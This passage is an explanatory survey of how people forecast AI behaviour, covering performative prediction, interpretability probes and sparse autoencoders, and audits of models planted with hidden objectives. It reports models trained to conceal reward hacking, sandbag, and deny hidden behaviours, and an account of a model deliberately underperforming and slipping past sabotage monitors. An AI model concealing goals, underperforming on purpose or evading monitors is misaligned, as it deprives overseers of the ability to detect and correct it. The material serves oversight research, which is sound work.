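People outside an organisation can also adapt to its measures, sometimes without knowing the measures exist. *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, such as a traffic forecast that changes which roads drivers take. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a lender that charges more interest to people its model rates as likely to default, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

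Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution *D*. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model, so it is written *D*(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. Retraining fits new parameters to *D*(θ), but deploying the new model changes the distribution again.

Suppose a group of borrowers defaults 10 percent of the time at the normal interest rate. The lender raises their interest in line with the predicted default rate *p*, and their actual rate becomes

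10% + 0.5*p*.

The first model, trained on old records, predicts that 10 percent of borrowers will default, but 15 percent do. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 15 percent, and 17.5 percent of borrowers default. With further retraining, both figures settle at 20 percent. The model is then perfectly calibrated for this group, although the lender's pricing causes half of the defaults. If the factor were 1 or more instead of 0.5, the predictions would keep rising until every borrower defaulted.

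Calibration hides the problem in this example. A rise in defaults after the first release would be a warning, though the lender might blame the economy. To find the cause, the lender could charge the normal rate to a few of the borrowers, chosen at random, and compare their default rate with that of the rest.

These borrowers are not gaming the model, because gaming requires people to know what the model measures and change that instead of the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that predicts how well a child will do at school partly from the number of books at home. A family that learns this can buy books, which raises the child's predicted performance even if the child never reads them. This is an example of causal Goodhart, described earlier.

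Predictions of failure can also be performative. If the company's staff take over every conversation that a predictor marks as risky, few of those conversations will end in a wrong promise. A predictor retrained on these results may learn that gift returns are safe, just as the pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. Leaving a small random share of the marked conversations to the assistant would prevent this, but the assistant would make a few wrong promises.

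### Writing for a machine that ranks

Website owners have long written for search engines. Many people now read answers from language models that choose which pages to cite, so owners have a reason to write for those models instead. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen if many owners did so repeatedly.

They started with documents that answered 20 queries in each of six areas, such as retail, news and debate. Each of the 20 rounds then had three main steps:

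1. A language model ranked the documents for each query.
2. A simple statistical model compared the top 10 percent with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and the number of citations, and picked the five that best distinguished them.
3. A second language model rewrote a random selection of the losing documents, about 29 percent per round, to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. It had instructions to preserve the facts.

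A third language model, from a different company, judged the documents' quality at the start and after every fifth round. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between quality and similarity to the winners, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Between the start and round 20, the correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. The largest fall was for general web pages, from 0.202 to 0.095.

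The average quality of the documents hardly changed, and in retail it rose, so someone who monitored only that average would have concluded that nothing was wrong. In every area, top-ranked documents also became easier to tell from the others by their features, which could look like a sign that the ranking was working well. Only a comparison between the features that the ranking favoured and a separate judgement of quality revealed the problem.

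Rewriting alone does not seem to explain the result. When Gao, Su and colleagues had documents rewritten towards random targets, the correlation barely changed in retail and debate. In news it dropped by 0.036, about a third of the drop with the normal procedure, so rewriting of any kind may cause some of the decline there.

The correlations were weak even at the start, so the simulation shows the winners' features going from a poor guide to quality to a worse one. The researchers measured similarity to the winners' five features, not rank itself, so the ranking model might still have recognised good documents by qualities outside the 25 features. Real website owners would know less about what the model favours, but they could plan ahead and copy one another, and the operators could change the model in response. An operator could detect such a decline with a held-out measure, such as people's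 judgements of a few high-ranking and low-ranking pages.

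## What looking inside the system adds to prediction

So far the company has judged its assistant on behavioural evidence: what customers ask, what it replies and what happens afterwards. The model's developer can also record the numbers the model computes while producing a reply, and some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to explain or predict its behaviour.

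### An explanation that fits every past case

Suppose the assistant has decided 200 requests for refunds on glassware, paying whenever a message contained a photograph. The returns form required a photograph from anyone reporting damage, and in all 200 cases the assistant paid if the glass had arrived broken and refused otherwise. When staff ask why, it gives the sensible answer that it refunds damaged goods, which fits every case. The company then drops the photograph requirement, and the assistant refuses the next customer, who describes a shattered vase but attaches no photograph.

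Anyone who believed the explanation would have confidently forecast a refund. A colleague who had only the 200 records might have noticed that none of them involved damage without a photograph, and would have been less sure. The explanation made the forecast worse, although none of the records contradicted it.

An explanation provides predictive understanding if someone who has it forecasts the system's behaviour on new inputs better than someone who has only the behavioural evidence. An explanation can satisfy a reader without improving their forecasts. The Explanation View's test is whether a clinician can understand why a system produced its output, but a false explanation can make her feel that she does. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) likewise distinguishes explanations that convince people from those that accurately represent the model's reasoning.

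### What models' own explanations are worth

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Each model answered yes or no and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then forecast the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details. It made one forecast without the explanation and one with it. If its accuracy is *A*₀ without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

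NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

The gain from an explanation is the net share of the predictor's mistakes that it removes. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent. A negative gain means the explanation misleads the predictor.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong forecast.

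One of these resembles the glassware example. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

The predictors were language models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can bypass the explanations they receive, so there is good reason to count only the improvement over a forecast made without the explanation. A larger worry is that most of the cases were tidy lists of facts with a yes-or-no answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are closer to the failures a company wants to foresee. In that study, explanations from two Qwen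 models did not help predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves, they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

A developer can also make a model more predictable without anyone understanding it better. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow its stated rules, which raised a predictor's accuracy from 73.0 to 78.5 percent even when the predictor could not see the rules. Accuracy rose partly, perhaps, because the model's behaviour had moved towards a standard that outsiders already expected.

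### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Probes, which gave the warnings of repetitive loops in the PREWARN study, read one property from these numbers. To build a probe for wrong promises, a developer would record the activations *h* for several thousand replies that people had already marked as right or wrong. It would then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

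*w* · *h* + *b*

is high for wrong promises and low for other replies. Computing the score for a new reply costs almost nothing. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to this "really boring technique". However, a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies wrong promises, such as an apologetic tone. It also needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of the failure.

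Other methods try to list what a model represents without choosing a property in advance. Amodei explains that this is hard because a model stores more concepts than it has units, so most units respond to a mix of unrelated things. To separate these, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these components, called features, match concepts that people recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

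A circuit is a group of features that act on one another. When someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin. Because a circuit describes steps in a computation, it could in principle be used to predict the model's answer for a city nobody has tried.

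Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it, so researchers test this by changing the internal state and watching the output. If suppressing the Texas feature stopped the model from answering "Austin", that would be evidence that the feature helped cause the answer. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also build a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on one kind of prompt from those on a contrasting kind, then add this vector to the activations while the model answers something else. Gradient attribution, a related method that takes less computation, calculates how much the output would change if the model's representation of each part of the input changed slightly.

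### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers rarely know everything that is wrong with a real model, so they test interpretability tools on models in which they have planted a problem. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and to conceal it when questioned. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Amodei describes what appears to be the same exercise and reports that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

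This experiment shows that auditors can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but not that they have to look inside the model to do it. It also introduced a technique that uses only the model's text, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal things the model has learned to hide when speaking as an assistant.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools on many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

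With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts, then collected the answers. With these, the investigator succeeded in 51.6 to 58.0 percent of audits, more than with any tool that used activations. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

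The value of tools that look inside a model also depended on how the model was trained. On models that had read documents describing their behaviour and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by almost 4 points. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

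Human auditors have struggled too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute asked a team to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified one model correctly, and two when it could also retrain the models. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. Probes were more informative than questioning but also raised false alarms about harmless models. The experiment by Marks and colleagues had no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms. Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often such audits fail.

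### Ten examples and a forecast

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well one can forecast what a model will do next, which is a slightly different task from finding a planted behaviour. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned no explanations, and some learned to give a false rule based on other facts.

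A forecaster, itself built from language models, saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others. It could also receive one further kind of evidence about the same ten decisions:

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
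| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were honest, but was slightly worse than not asking when they were false. Relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution, helped in all three conditions. When the explanations were false, it raised accuracy by 3.7 points, removing about 15 percent of the forecaster's mistakes. The sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

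To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each method gave high scores to the facts that the model's decision depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained more than half of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2 percent or less for the feature-based methods. The feature-based methods could show that the model represented a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected its decision.

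They also prove a limit on what any inside tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output carries about the next decision, beyond what the past decisions, the model's explanation and the new input already provide. The best achievable accuracy then rises by at most

√(*I*/2).

A fair coin toss carries 0.69 units of information on this scale. A tool that adds 0.005 units can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, however it is used.

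Evidence from inside the system helped most when behavioural evidence was scarce. After only three decisions, relevance patching improved forecasts by about 10 points for the models that gave no explanation or a false one, and the advantage shrank with more decisions. This is encouraging for rare failures, because a company will have seen few or no examples of them. But a simple program that saw only the ten decisions, and searched for rules of the right general form, reached 78.5 percent on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. Knowing what sort of rule to look for therefore helped about as much as looking inside, though nobody knows this for a language model that talks to customers.

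The test models may also have made the tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some of the *Pando* models had lost part of their ability to hold a conversation. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the better its rule was recovered by the logit lens, an inside tool that translates activations from the middle of the computation into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that planting one narrow behaviour leaves unusually clear traces, so a real problem might be harder to find. Audits of planted behaviour could therefore understate or overstate how well inside tools would work on a product.

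### When the model writes down its reasoning

A model's written reasoning can be read without access to its activations, and it can reveal intentions that don't show in its final answer. Yet when Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their grader, the mean error of their forecasts rose only from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, and the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115). The grader used the reasoning only to label replies the model had already written, so the experiment did not test whether reading it helps predict how the model will respond to a new request.

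A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces its answer. The model generates the reasoning word by word, like any other text, and the words need not describe everything that happens in the activations. The model may compute an answer early and then write the kind of reasons that usually go with it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that models' explanations come from genuine introspection, and notes that the same question can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. Written reasoning is probably most informative when a task is so hard that the model has to write down intermediate results to solve it.

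In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

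OpenAI's system card for Astra describes the decrease in the model's monitorability as "substantial", The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, but still concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on reading the reasoning.

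The decrease also makes it harder to interpret the fall in flags for Astra in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. If a monitor catches 90 percent of one model's misbehaviour and 60 percent of its successor's, and each model misbehaves 100 times, flags will fall from 90 to 60 even though behaviour has not improved.

Future designs may leave less of a model's reasoning for people to read. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped transformer, a design in which text can pass through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes its next word. Safety experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might".

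### Is inside evidence the only route to unseen failures?

The strongest case for looking inside concerns deception. A model that deceives people will produce the behaviour its testers hope to see, so in Amodei's words "external behavior is not reliable". He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. In 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years.

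Goodhart's law is another reason to look inside the system. Developers heavily train what a model says, so a friendly answer may show only that training rewarded friendliness. They put less direct pressure on the model's activations, so these could remain better evidence. That advantage would disappear if a developer trained the model to score well on a probe of its activations, because the probe would then be another optimised proxy.

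In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that "neither interpretability nor black box methods" offer a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people. He used to believe that interpretability was the only such path. Current tools describe activations imperfectly, so a researcher who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one. A clean record of behaviour doesn't rule out deception either.

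Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, but he still wants to use interpretability as one imperfect method among several. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing complicated ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex techniques.

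The experiments with planted behaviour support Nanda's current view more than the one he abandoned. In one group of *AuditBench* models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 audits using ordinary chat, and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation and criticism of government. Looking inside can therefore suggest a problem that nobody has described to the investigator. But a tool that made the model continue many prepared openings found the same behaviour in 15 of the 16 audits, and the planted behaviours also showed up in conversation if someone asked the right questions. Looking inside could matter most for failures that no practical test would trigger, but these audits did not test that.

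A tool that looks inside the system can be worth having even if it catches fewer failures than other methods, as long as it catches some that they miss. Suppose behavioural testing misses 40 of 100 kinds of failure, and the inside tool misses 60. If their misses are independent, both miss only 24 kinds. If the tool finds only failures that testing already found, both miss 40. If spending the same money on more behavioural testing would cut its misses from 40 to 30, the inside tool must find more than 10 of those 40 to be the better purchase.

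The support assistant's company cannot make this choice itself, because it rents the model and has no access to the activations. It could ask the developer which failures the developer's tools for looking inside the model found that testing had missed, and whether those tools improved the developer's forecasts of behaviour on new inputs.
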